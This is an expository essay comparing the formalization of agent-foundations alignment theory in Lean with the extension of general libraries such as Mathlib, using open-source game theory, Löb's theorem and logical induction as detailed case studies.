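# Formalizing alignment theory or extending general mathematical libraries: which use of effort helps alignment more

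## What is being chosen between

Formalization means writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs in a language that a computer can check completely. People write and check these proofs in a program called a proof assistant. The main one here is Lean 4, which is also a general programming language. Some research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, consists of theorems about idealized agents. In 2026, several groups published Lean versions of some of these theorems.

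The same people could spend the same months formalizing alignment theorems or extending general mathematical libraries. Alignment theorems rely on standard mathematics such as fixed-point theorems, computability and probability, and the shared libraries of formal mathematics have gaps in these areas. Filling a gap helps anyone who later needs the result, including alignment researchers, while formalizing an alignment theorem helps a smaller audience more directly. Which does more for alignment depends on how people write, check and maintain formal mathematics.

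### A theorem in Lean

Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, give a very small specimen. In words: if a natural number x is less than 2, then x + 3 is less than 5. In Lean, with the wording slightly changed:

```
theorem add_three (x : Nat) (small : x < 2) : x + 3 < 5 :=
  Nat.add_lt_add_right small 3
```

The text between the theorem's name and `:=` is the statement that if a natural number x is less than 2, then x + 3 is less than 5. The assumption that x is less than 2 is named `small`. `Nat`, `+` and `<` are definitions that come with Lean. Everything after `:=` is the proof, which has a single step. An existing lemma, `Nat.add_lt_add_right`, allows adding the same number to both sides of an inequality. Applying it to `small` and 3 gives x + 3 < 2 + 3, and Lean computes that 2 + 3 is 5.

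A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks every step of the finished proof and accepts or rejects it, whether a person or an AI model wrote it. The kernel accepts axioms without proof. Lean has three standard ones: `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal in the quotient, and `Classical.choice` picks an element from any non-empty type. An author can add further axioms, or can write the placeholder `sorry` in place of a proof, in which case Lean prints a warning but still lets other proofs use the statement. As Rammal and colleagues point out, a theorem can therefore look fully proved and still depend on a lemma that nobody has proved. The command `#print axioms` exposes this, and Rothgang (2026), in *Introduction to Mathlib*, advises reviewers to check that it lists nothing beyond the standard three.

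The kernel does not check whether the statement is the one its author had in mind. If the specimen had `x < 0` instead of `x < 2`, the theorem would be valid but empty, and Lean would accept a proof of any conclusion, because no natural number is less than 0. Statement fidelity is whether a formal statement means what the informal theorem meant. To judge it, a human must read the trusted base, which is the definitions and axioms that give the statement its meaning. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, considers a wrong statement with a valid proof worse than no proof. A milder problem, in which a result proves less than the theorem it is named after, is common enough that careful projects keep a record of it. *formal-mathfin*, a Lean library of mathematical finance, lists 804 results from the literature and marks 19 of them as having this problem.

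### Mathlib

Most theorems of interest need much more groundwork than that example. Before anyone can state a theorem about compact metric spaces, someone has to define metrics, topological spaces and compactness, and prove the lemmas that connect them. The Lean project's website compares redoing this work each time to writing your own basic data structures for every new program.

Mathlib is the shared, human-reviewed library that holds this groundwork for Lean. In August 2026 Rothgang, who works on it at the University of Bonn, put its size at 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions (software generates many of these), from 770 contributors. In July, Buzzard (*Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, 2026) put its length at 2.3 million lines after nine years of work. Algebra and category theory are well represented, but Rammal and colleagues found large gaps in differential geometry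 and partial differential equations.

Mathlib's contributors keep everything in one integrated library because they think any part of mathematics may have to work with any other. They also prefer general forms. For example, Mathlib has no separate definition of a vector space, because a vector space is a special case of a module. This generality is much of what makes the library reusable, but someone who needs only a special case for an alignment proof may have to prove a good deal more before the result fits the library.

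### Agent foundations

The theorems on the alignment side come mostly from agent foundations, the mathematical study of how idealized agents reason, learn, decide and trust other agents. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the field's problems by contrast with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an agent that considers every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable and separate from its environment. A real agent is part of the world it acts on, smaller than that world and made of the same material, and it can reason about and change itself.

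Four problem areas follow from this. Decision theory is about what it means to compare actions when an agent's own choice is just another fact about the world. Embedded world-models are about how an agent can reason when the true world is too large to be among its hypotheses. Robust delegation is about an agent that builds, or has to trust, a successor more intelligent than itself. Subsystem alignment is about keeping the parts of an agent from pursuing goals of their own.

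Informal reasoning goes astray easily here, as the five-and-ten problem shows. An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It searches for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take the 5 I get x, and if I take the 10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. One would expect it to take the 10. Given enough time to search, it takes the 5, because of Löb's theorem:

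□(□P → P) → □P

Löb's theorem says that if one can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then one can prove P. Suppose an agent must choose between $5 and $10 and acts on what it can prove about each choice. Let P be "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If P had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5. P would then be true, since the first half holds and the second half holds because the agent does not take the $10. The agent's own logic can prove all this, so by Löb's theorem P is provable. The agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5, although it could have had $10.

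Four bodies of theory matter most for the comparison:

- Open-source game theory studies programs that read one another's source code; in its best-known result, two programs that cooperate only if they can prove the other will cooperate do end up cooperating, provided their proof searches are long enough.
- Logical induction is a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, such that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits from those probabilities at limited risk.
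- Infra-Bayesianism replaces the single probability distribution of ordinary Bayesian reasoning with a set of distributions and judges actions by the worst case, so that an agent can have guarantees in a world it cannot model exactly.
- The expected-utility theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern states that anyone whose preferences between gambles obey four axioms chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

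The last of these is settled textbook mathematics, but much of the rest of the field is not. In *Agent foundations*, Altair describes the field as the study of a real phenomenon almost entirely through mathematics, in which researchers are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones. One commenter objects that without experiments nothing ties such mathematics to reality, and that most elegant mathematics never finds a use. Another replies that Turing machines and information theory began as this kind of thinking.

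If researchers abandon a definition in alignment theory, a formalization that depends on it loses most of its value, while a fixed-point theorem in a general library stays useful to someone. But trying to write a doubtful definition down exactly may be the quickest way to learn what is wrong with it.

### Three places to put the work

Researchers can formalize an alignment theorem in its own repository. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) does this with about 159,000 lines of Lean, written in roughly two months, and ten new definitions that a reader has to trust. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026) covers some of the same theory on a smaller scale, with nine programs and proofs written by hand. Researchers doing this alignment-specific formalization need nobody's approval and can shape every definition to suit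 the theorem. But the result is a downstream project, which builds on a shared library and has to follow that library's changes.

A result added to Mathlib, Lean's general mathematical library, reaches every Lean user once it has passed human review. Some material that alignment needs may not qualify. Rothgang calls the proper scope of Mathlib controversial and says it is limited in practice by what its maintainers know and how much they can review. His examples include combinatorial game theory and computability. A theorem about two particular programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma would be even harder to get accepted.

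The specialist general library lies between these. *Foundation*, by Saitou and Noguchi, covers first-order logic, incompleteness and provability logic for Lean, and itself depends on Mathlib. Duclaux and colleagues built on it, so they did not have to start by formalizing how arithmetic can express statements about proofs. A library of this kind can go deeper into one subject than Mathlib does, but it relies on far fewer people. *Foundation* lists two main developers.

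Results can also move from a separate project into the library it depends on, which is called upstreaming. The formalization of Carleson's theorem on Fourier series has between 35,000 and 40,000 lines, and Rothgang judges many of its basics in harmonic analysis suitable for Mathlib. An alignment project could add to a general library in the same way, if someone does the extra work of generalizing and submitting the parts that others can use. General results can now also go into AI-written libraries such as Tau Ceti.

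### Benefits and costs

Formalization can find errors, which is the benefit people think of first. Rothgang does not expect this to be the biggest benefit for mathematics at large, because the foundations of most fields are sound and mistakes in new papers come to light when others try to reuse the results. Fewer people reuse results in agent foundations, so mistakes there may go unnoticed for longer. Duclaux and colleagues refuted an example in a 2022 paper by Critch, Dennis and Russell and checked the refutation in Lean, though it follows from Löb's theorem and a careful reader could have found it on paper. In a clearer case, described by Buzzard, a formalization tool produced a counterexample to a claim in an AI-written exposition that he had read without noticing the error.

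Formal work also requires exact definitions. Critch, Dennis and Russell let their programs use any proof system that extends Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the natural numbers, and meets a list of efficiency assumptions. Duclaux and colleagues specified a single system, including the rule for counting the symbols in a proof. Almost all of this benefit comes from formalizing alignment theory, because standard mathematics mostly has exact definitions already.

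General libraries have the advantage in reuse, because readers can rely on a good general definition in every later theorem that uses it without studying it again. In July 2026 a colleague sent Buzzard a 1,076-line Lean file, written by AI, with a counterexample to an old question of Grothendieck's. He satisfied himself that it was right in less than five minutes. The statement used only concepts from Mathlib, so he could trust that `HopfAlgebra` meant what mathematicians mean by a Hopf algebra. If the file had used its own definitions, he would have had to study them first.

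The remaining benefit is help to AI provers, models that write formal proofs. The kernel can grade their attempts during training without a human or another model as judge. Rammal and colleagues doubt that the current alternatives, problems with short checkable answers or AI judges, will scale to research-level mathematics. A fuller library also gives a prover more lemmas to use.

Formal proofs take work to write, review and maintain, but writing them now takes far less human effort than it did. The Carleson project took 28 contributors. By Buzzard's account, an OpenAI model steered by one person wrote 1.2 million lines in three weeks. A reply under a forum comment by jlebar (2026) quotes Buzzard as saying that, according to Anthropic's researchers, an autoformalization of Fermat's Last Theorem (an AI translation from informal mathematics into formal proof) took 11 days. That report is second-hand,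 but it fits the trend.

Lean and Mathlib keep changing, so a downstream project either stays on an old version or needs someone to repair it. Within Mathlib, automatic checks run over the library before a change goes in, so whoever makes the change has to deal with what it breaks.

### What stays scarce

The division of labour in recent projects suggests that people will still have to choose between the two kinds of work even if AI writes most of the proofs. Duclaux and colleagues designed the definitions, statements and architecture themselves, and left most of the Lean code to AI agents. Rammal and colleagues, whose system turned 26 textbooks into 500,000 lines of Lean, describe what can go wrong when agents handle the statements too. An agent may state a theorem for only one family of groups when it should cover all groups, or build into a definition what a separate theorem should prove.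 They have three AI judges score each statement for such faults. Some of the checking is therefore moving to machines as well, though a judge's score is a much weaker guarantee than the Lean kernel's check of a proof.

Miranda argues that a human now has much less to read, since checking a short statement takes far less work than checking a long proof. That holds best where the terms have settled meanings. Any algebraist can say whether a formal definition of a Hopf algebra describes the right object, but only the few people who know the theory can judge whether a formal definition captures what alignment researchers mean by trust between agents, and they may disagree. Mathlib is also short of reviewers. It has 60, of whom 28 can accept a contribution, and Rothgang warns that AI-generated submissions risk burning them out when the senders don't understand what they are submitting.

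Expert attention is the resource to allocate, and there seems to be no published argument about how to divide it between alignment theorems and general libraries. Rothgang asks people to contribute to Mathlib for the sake of mathematics. Miranda wants Lean to be used for the oversight of AI, but does not discuss which theorems should come first. The comparison therefore has to rest on how much effort particular projects took and who has used them since. This evidence will only partly settle whether someone else would have done the work anyway. Hundreds of people extend Mathlib for reasons unrelated to alignment, while few people outside the field seem likely to formalize infra-Bayesianism.

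## Open-source game theory, built on a logic library

Duclaux and colleagues formalized open-source game theory on top of *Foundation*, a logic library that two people in Japan had built for reasons unrelated to alignment. Their project is a good test of how much work a general library can save alignment researchers, and how much general mathematics they still have to write themselves.

### Programs that read each other

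The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the open-source version, each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this setting in 2004 and proposed a simple program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither gains by switching to a different program, because the other's program would then defect. But if the players write the same idea in slightly different code, their programs will defect against each other.

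Bárász and colleagues (2014) made cooperation depend on what the opponent does, however its code is written. Their programs, called modal agents, choose according to what formal arithmetic can prove about the opponent, with no limit on the length of the proofs. No real program can search through infinitely many proofs, so Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied programs with a limit. Their main example is DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which Duclaux and colleagues call DupocBot. In simplified code:

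```
def DupocBot(k, opponent):
    if a proof of at most k symbols exists that
       "opponent cooperates with DupocBot(k)":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

Its mirror image, CupodBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect.

No opponent can exploit DupocBot. It cooperates only if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates too, and the proof system proves only true statements. It therefore defects against a program that always defects. If k is large enough for the proof to fit, it cooperates with a program that always cooperates.

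The hard case is DupocBot against a copy of itself. Both copies cooperate if k is large. By the same reasoning, two copies of CupodBot defect against each other, although CupodBot looks like the friendlier program. Cooperation between the DupocBots seems impossible at first, because each search succeeds only if the other copy cooperates, which depends on the other copy's search, and so on. No finite proof seems able to contain this regress, and if both searches failed, both copies would defect. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the DupocBots would do, around 95% predicted defection. Critch argued in a blog post, *osgt is weird*, that people should understand such results much better before they build many agents that can read and write code.

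### Löb's theorem, step by step

Two copies of DupocBot cooperate because of Löb's theorem, which also makes the agent in the five-and-ten problem take the $5. Let ⊢ A mean that the proof system proves A, and let □A be the sentence of arithmetic stating that a proof of A exists. Arithmetic can express this because one can code sentences and proofs as numbers. The theorem is then:

If ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P.

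The derivation uses three facts about provability, the derivability conditions, and one way of constructing sentences:

- D1: if ⊢ A, then ⊢ □A. When a proof exists, the system can confirm that it exists.
- D2: ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). The system can prove that joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A gives a proof of B.
- D3: ⊢ □A → □□A. The system can prove D1 about itself.
- The diagonal lemma: for any property of sentences that arithmetic can express, some sentence is provably equivalent to the claim that this same sentence has the property.

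Take the property "if this sentence is provable, then P". The diagonal lemma gives a sentence Ψ with

⊢ Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → P).

Now assume ⊢ □P → P.

1. One half of the equivalence is ⊢ Ψ → (□Ψ → P).
2. By D1, ⊢ □(Ψ → (□Ψ → P)).
3. By D2, ⊢ □Ψ → □(□Ψ → P).
4. By D2 again, ⊢ □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □P).
5. By D3, ⊢ □Ψ → □□Ψ. With step 4, this gives ⊢ □Ψ → □P.
6. With the assumption, ⊢ □Ψ → P.
7. Step 6 is the right-hand side of the equivalence, so ⊢ Ψ.
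8. By D1, ⊢ □Ψ.
9. Steps 6 and 8 give ⊢ P.

For two copies of DupocBot, let P be "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". If a proof of P exists, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, which makes P true. The system can prove this from the source code alone, so the assumption □P → P holds and P is provable. This avoids the regress, because Ψ refers to itself directly and the whole proof is finite. Critch and colleagues find this explanation somewhat unsatisfying, since Ψ has little to do with the programs. They conjecture that there is a more direct proof that refers to itself as a whole and doesn't need Ψ.

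### What the length limit costs

The derivation above ignores the length of proofs, but DupocBot(k) only searches for proofs of at most k symbols. The derivation therefore needs a version of Löb's theorem in which the proof of P fits within that limit. Critch published one in 2019. Roughly, if the system can prove, for all large k, that a proof of P with at most k symbols would make P true, then for all large enough k, P has a proof of that length or shorter.

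The bounded theorem needs a bounded form of D3. If a sentence has a proof of ℓ symbols, the system must be able to confirm this with a second proof that is not too much longer. Critch and colleagues assumed that the second proof is at most a constant times as long as the first. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, in their own system, its length is at most a polynomial in ℓ of degree 16. This bound is much weaker but still good enough, because the argument applies it only to proofs whose length grows like a power of log k. Even the sixteenth power of such a length is far smaller than k when k is large.

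This one bound took up most of the formalization. Duclaux and colleagues give the size of each part, and the number of days on which someone committed code to it:

| Part of the project | Days with commits | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Proof system, coding of programs, diagonal lemma, and bounded Löb's theorem with the length bound as an assumption | 4 | 23,000 |
| Proof of the length bound | 5 | 96,000 |
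| Outcomes for pairs of twelve programs | 8 | 20,000 |
| Extension to programs with partial information about each other | 2 | 14,000 |
| Reading guide and audit | 5 | 6,000 |

The length bound accounts for 60% of the lines. It is a theorem about proofs in arithmetic, and logicians could use it for work unrelated to the Prisoner's Dilemma. So although the project's aim is specific to alignment, most of its content is general logic.

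The first part gave Duclaux and colleagues a Lean proof that two copies of DupocBot cooperate, with the length bound as an explicit assumption. The next 96,000 lines removed that assumption. The gain for alignment is modest, since the theory's conclusions stayed the same. The work probably took only a modest amount of human time, because agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. There were commits on 23 days over two months, which would be very few for 159,000 lines written by hand, though days with commits are a poor measure of working time.

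### What a reader has to trust

The finished project has about 11,000 theorems and lemmas, no `sorry`, and no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. A reader has to trust ten definitions, which specify the axioms of the proof system, the length of a proof, bounded provability, the numbers and names that stand for programs and formulas, and the rules that determine what a program plays.

Some of these definitions involve choices. For example, a proof in *Foundation* is a tree of steps, each with a list of formulas. Duclaux and colleagues count every symbol in every list, and also the terms that serve as examples when a step proves that something exists, so that only finitely many proofs fit under any limit. A different way of counting could be just as reasonable and would change how large k has to be before two copies of DupocBot cooperate.

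The ten definitions also rest on *Foundation*'s definitions of formulas, derivations and provability, which Duclaux and colleagues trust as a library. This seems reasonable, because the library contains proofs of textbook theorems about those definitions. If its definition of provability were badly wrong, a proof of Gödel's theorems about it would probably fail. The ten new definitions have been tested much less in this way.

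The Lean proofs establish how the programs would behave, without running them. A search through all proofs of up to k symbols always ends, but it takes far too long in practice. Critch and colleagues conjectured that two copies of DUPOC with a cleverer search could run on an ordinary computer and cooperate, but the formalization does not attempt this.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot plays CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but they could not prove it. The two programs are mirror images, but they rejected an argument from symmetry because swapping C and D in the programs does not swap them inside the proof checker.

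Duclaux and colleagues designed a proof system in which the exchange works there too. They add two constants to the language of arithmetic, one for each action. A new axiom states that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without fixing which is which, and the system also includes this axiom with the constants exchanged. Exchanging the two constants throughout any proof in this system gives a valid proof of the exchanged statement with exactly the same number of symbols. This works because the axioms of Peano arithmetic do not mention the constants, the rules of logic treat all constants alike, and the exchange turns each version of the new axiom into the other.

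A sentence can mention a program only through its code number, and an ordinary numeral for that number stays the same when the two constants are exchanged. Duclaux and colleagues therefore name most programs with an expression that computes the code number from the constants. Exchanging the constants then turns the name of DupocBot into the name of CupodBot.

It follows that replacing both programs in a match with their mirror images flips both actions. Suppose DupocBot plays a against CupodBot, and CupodBot plays b. Replacing both programs gives the same match with the two programs swapped. CupodBot takes DupocBot's place, so it must play the opposite of a. But it still plays b, so b is the opposite of a, meaning one program cooperates and the other defects. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the value of k.

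Both searches fail in this match, although each program is looking for a proof of something true. Critch and colleagues expected that a solution would have to show directly that one search runs out while the other program cannot prove that it does. The symmetry argument avoids having to show this.

Lean's checking was not essential to this result, since Duclaux and colleagues also give the same short argument in ordinary mathematics. The argument depends on a proof system with every detail fixed, but people could have fixed those details on paper. As a result of fixing them, the answer covers only this one system, which its designers built to be symmetric, and not every system that Critch and colleagues allow. If proofs about defection took one symbol more than the matching proofs about cooperation, the symmetry argument would fail.

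### A wrong answer to an easy exercise

The published example that Duclaux and colleagues refuted concerns a program called DIMCID, which defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" and otherwise cooperates. Critch and colleagues set its match against a program that always cooperates as an easy exercise, with the answer that both cooperate. That answer is wrong, though it seems right at first because the opponent never defects.

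In logic, however, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. If DIMCID defects, then "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is true, whoever the opponent is. Let P be "DIMCID defects". Adding a few symbols to a proof of P turns it into a proof of the "if" statement, and DIMCID defects when it finds that proof. So a proof of P would make P true, and P is therefore provable by the bounded version of Löb's theorem. For large k, DIMCID defects against every opponent, including one that always cooperates.

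Critch and colleagues use nearly the same argument right after the exercise, to show that two copies of DIMCID defect against each other. Even so, the wrong answer had stood since 2022, and Duclaux and colleagues do not describe how they noticed it. Formalization certainly protects against repeating the mistake, because Lean would reject any proof of the wrong answer.

The correction also settles an open problem from the 2022 paper, the outcome of DupocBot against DIMCID. DIMCID always defects, so DupocBot can never prove that DIMCID cooperates, and both defect.

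### Nine outcomes still open

The twelve programs in the main part of the formalization make 78 pairs, including each program paired with itself. Duclaux and colleagues determined the outcome for 69 of them. The other nine depend on an open question in logic.

One of the nine is DupocBot against CupodTrollBot, a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is literally CupodBot. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. DupocBot is a different program, so the search fails and CupodTrollBot cooperates. DupocBot will also cooperate if it can prove that CupodTrollBot does. But CupodTrollBot cooperates only because its search fails, so DupocBot needs a proof of at most k symbols that a search through all proofs of at most k symbols finds nothing.

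Such a proof is not always available. One counterexample is a program that searches for a proof that it defects against itself, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, and the system would have proved something false. So the search fails and the program defects. If the system could always prove within k symbols that a failed search had failed, it could prove within k symbols that this program defects. The program would then find that proof, contradicting the fact that its search fails.

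This rules out a general method, but a short proof might still exist in a particular match. In all nine open cases, a short enough proof would also show that the system has a short proof of a limited form of its own consistency, namely that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. The system can prove this for each n, since only finitely many proofs need checking. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the length of the shortest such proof is at least n to some small positive power, but it is not known whether about n symbols are enough.

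For each open pair, a Lean theorem gives one outcome if the short proof exists and another if it does not. CupodTrollBot cooperates with DupocBot in both cases, while DupocBot cooperates if the proof exists and defects otherwise. Duclaux and colleagues treat another open problem from 2022, CupodBot against CIMCIC, in the same way. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. The three outcomes that Critch and colleagues left open all remain possible, but each now corresponds to a definite answer about which short proofs exist.

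A similar difficulty arises in the older theory, which has no length limits. Bárász and colleagues described PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. The second proof often requires showing that some search fails, which Peano arithmetic cannot do without assuming its own consistency, so PrudentBot uses a stronger system for that proof. Critch and colleagues asked for a version with a length limit. Duclaux and colleagues constructed one, but whether it cooperates with a copy of itself also depends on the open problem.

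Formalization probably contributed most here. On paper, people can easily assume that a program can verify a plain fact, such as that another program's search failed. The Lean project compiles only if every pair in the published table has either a proved outcome or an explicit statement of what the outcome depends on, so nobody can fill a gap with a plausible guess. People who only want to know whether the programs cooperate may be disappointed, because the result is mostly a list of questions that are still open.

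### What *Foundation* provided

*Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) describes the library's main results. The first incompleteness theorem states that if a theory contains a little arithmetic, has a suitably simple list of axioms, and proves no false statements of a certain basic kind, then there is some sentence it neither proves nor refutes. The second states that such a theory cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent and contains somewhat more arithmetic. Saitou and Noguchi also formalized Solovay's theorem, which shows that the general laws of provability are exactly those of GL, a modal logic in which □ means "it is provable that".

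People have formalized the incompleteness theorems since 1986, but Saitou and Noguchi know of no complete version before theirs that stays within arithmetic. Russell O'Connor assumed some of the facts needed for the second theorem, and Lawrence Paulson used finite sets in place of numbers. A version within arithmetic suited Duclaux and colleagues because their proof system is Peano arithmetic with two extra constants.

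The second theorem is laborious because it requires proving facts about formulas and proofs within arithmetic itself. Doing this directly means working in a formal system inside a formal system inside Lean. Saitou and Noguchi avoid much of this work by reasoning about models, the structures in which the axioms hold. They show in ordinary Lean that a statement is true in every model, and Gödel's completeness theorem then guarantees that a formal proof exists. Duclaux and colleagues use the same method in several places, including the length bound.

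This method also lets the library draw on Mathlib. According to the project's older handbook, by Formalized Formal Logic, someone reasoning about models can use much of the logic and algebra already in Mathlib. *Foundation* has a folder called Vorspiel (German for "prelude") for general definitions and theorems that Mathlib lacks.

Saitou, at Tohoku University, handles the overall design and most of the first-order logic and arithmetic. Noguchi, at Kobe University, handles modal logic and much of the routine maintenance. They have had grants from the Japan Science and Technology Agency, support from one company, and individual donations, and they ask for more on the project's front page. The code has been reorganized several times. The incompleteness proofs began in a separate repository and later moved into *Foundation*. An earlier version of *Foundation* had a section on modal logic that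 the current overview doesn't list, and provability logic is now in a separate package, FormalizedFormalLogic's *ProvabilityLogic*. Duclaux and colleagues cite one fixed version of *Foundation*, so these changes don't affect them, but they will have to adapt their code to use later improvements.

They used *Foundation* more for its basic definitions than for its famous theorems. They took four things from it: first-order arithmetic, the coding of formulas and proofs as numbers, the system of derivations, and the formula that expresses "d is a proof of x". They could not use the library's version of Löb's theorem as it stood because it ignores the length of proofs. They also proved their own diagonal lemma, presumably because the library's version covers plain arithmetic without the two extra constants.

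The dates in Saitou and Noguchi's paper allow a rough estimate of the work this saved. They began in 2023 and completed both incompleteness theorems in September 2024, without AI-generated code. Proving the second theorem requires nearly everything that Duclaux and colleagues reused. Building that material by the same methods would have taken one or two specialists perhaps nine to twenty months, probably working part-time, whereas the whole alignment project took two months.

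The library would save far less labour with the AI agents of 2026. Agents that produced 96,000 lines on the length bound could probably have rebuilt the groundwork in weeks. But Duclaux and colleagues would then have had to define formulas, substitution, derivations and coded proofs, and readers would have had to check these definitions as well as the ten. Sparing readers that extra checking is now the library's main benefit to a project like this one.

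### Other formalizations of the same theory

A. M. Berns's ModalAgents (2026), part of a Lean library called *Formalized Agent Foundations*, covers the modal agents of Bárász and colleagues. As Duclaux and colleagues describe it, provability in ModalAgents is unbounded, so it does not track proof lengths, and it has no evaluator to determine what a program plays. This makes the task much smaller, because Löb's theorem needs only D1 to D3 and the diagonal lemma, not the length bound that takes up 96,000 lines. Bárász and colleagues also gave a procedure that computes the result of any match between modal agents in finite time. The drawback of unbounded provability is that no physical computer could run these agents. Solovay's theorem in *Foundation* is more relevant to this version than to the bounded one, because it guarantees that calculations in GL agree with what arithmetic can prove.

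*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, is closer to the work of Duclaux and colleagues. It covers nine programs with limited proof search, which give 45 pairs. Besides handwritten proofs, the paper describes a system of AI agents that turns a plain-language description of a strategy into a Lean theorem about its outcome. The system re-proved 40 of the 45 outcomes without human help.

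It may be an earlier stage of the same project. Both papers formalize bounded proof search in Lean, use the verified outcomes to build a larger game between programs, and look for cooperative equilibria that the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma lacks. Duclaux and colleagues say their work is, as far as they know, the first formalization of the bounded theory, and they do not cite the ICML paper. The omission would be odd if another group had written that paper, but it does not prove that the authors are the same. If they are the same, there have been two separate efforts to formalize the theory; if not, there have been three. All date from 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the framework will stay in use.

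### What went back into the library

There is no sign that any of the new material has been added to *Foundation*. Duclaux and colleagues released their code as a supplement to the paper and do not mention upstreaming. Saitou and Noguchi thank several people for discussion and experiments during the library's development, but not Duclaux or any of the paper's other authors. There is also no sign yet that anyone else has built on the game theory code. *Foundation* has at least one group of outside users, Duclaux and colleagues, but general libraries can have small audiences too. The separate package for provability logic had five stars on Lean's package index at the start of August 2026.

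The definition of proof length, the formula for bounded provability and the length bound would be useful to logicians who study how long proofs have to be. Someone would first have to separate them from the two constants for C and D and restate them for a wider class of theories. Saitou and Noguchi have written some of their proofs in modal and provability logic with AI help, so they may be open to AI-written code. But the two of them would have to review it, and the length bound alone is 96,000 lines.

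## Logical induction and the mathematics it needs

DupocBot either finds a proof or gives up, but people often have well-founded opinions about mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. Logical induction, a 2016 theory also called Garrabrant induction after one of its inventors, describes how to express such opinions as probabilities. Ordinary probability theory is little help because it assumes that a reasoner already sees every logical consequence of its beliefs.

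Duclaux and colleagues could start their formalization from a finished logic library. Formalizing logical induction requires logic, a fixed-point theorem from topology, and a theory of efficient computation, and Lean's libraries are much weaker in the last two areas.

### A market in mathematical statements

The theory describes a reasoner as a market in which programs bet on sentences of mathematics. It has five main definitions.

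A **deductive process** is a program that produces a finite list of sentences for each day, where each list includes every sentence from the previous day's list. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

A **market** is a program that gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1 on each day. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 0.75 represents a probability of 75%. Every price is a fraction, so a program can write it down exactly.

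A **trader** is a program that produces a trading strategy for each day. The strategy is a formula that turns the prices up to and including that day into a list of purchases and sales, all at the current price. The formula must be continuous, so a tiny change in prices cannot cause a sudden change in the trades. A trader is efficient if it produces its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

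**Exploitation** means making unlimited profits at limited risk. A plausible world on day n assigns true or false to every sentence without contradicting that day's list by the rules of propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not"). The trader's cash and shares have a total value in each plausible world. A trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and all plausible worlds, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit.

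The **logical induction criterion** is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A market that meets it is a logical inductor.

For example, suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50 forever, and a trader buys one share each day. Until the deductive process lists the sentence, the trader has lost everything it paid in some plausible worlds. Once the sentence is listed, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader's losses stop growing and its profit grows by $0.50 a day without limit.

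A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem, but neither A nor B is provable. Ten shares in A at $0.20 and ten in B at $0.30 cost $5 together. Once "A or B" is on the list, the shares are worth at least $10 in total in every plausible world.

Many good properties of a logical inductor follow from the criterion because some efficient trader could exploit any market that lacked one of them. For instance, the price of each sentence must converge. If a price kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could buy one share whenever it was low and sell it whenever it was high. Logical inductors also learn to give high probabilities to theorems that are easy to list but hard to prove, long before the proofs appear.

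A logical inductor also trusts its future self, in the sense that it expects its later prices to be more accurate than its present ones. This property matters more for alignment because it gives researchers a model for the problem of robust delegation.

### Setting the price of one sentence

The criterion would be of little use if no market could meet it, so the existence proof constructs one that does. The central part of the proof is a procedure called the market maker, which sets each day's prices so that a given trader cannot gain from them. The procedure looks circular, since the trade depends on the prices and the prices have to account for the trade.

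With one sentence, the problem is simple enough to solve by hand. Let T(p) be the number of shares the trader buys at price p, with a negative number for a sale. The market maker needs a price that the following function leaves unchanged:

f(p) = clip(p + T(p))

Here clip replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. The function raises the price if the trader would buy and lowers it if the trader would sell.

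- If T(p) = 1 − 2p, the trader buys when the price is low and sells when it is high. Then f(p) = 1 − p, and the only price it leaves unchanged is 0.5. At that price the trader doesn't trade.
- If T(p) = 0.2 at every price, then f raises every price below 1, so the only unchanged price is 1. The trader pays $0.20 for 0.2 shares, which will pay out $0.20 at most.

At an unchanged price, the trader does nothing, buys at $1, or sells at $0, so it cannot profit whether the sentence is true or false.

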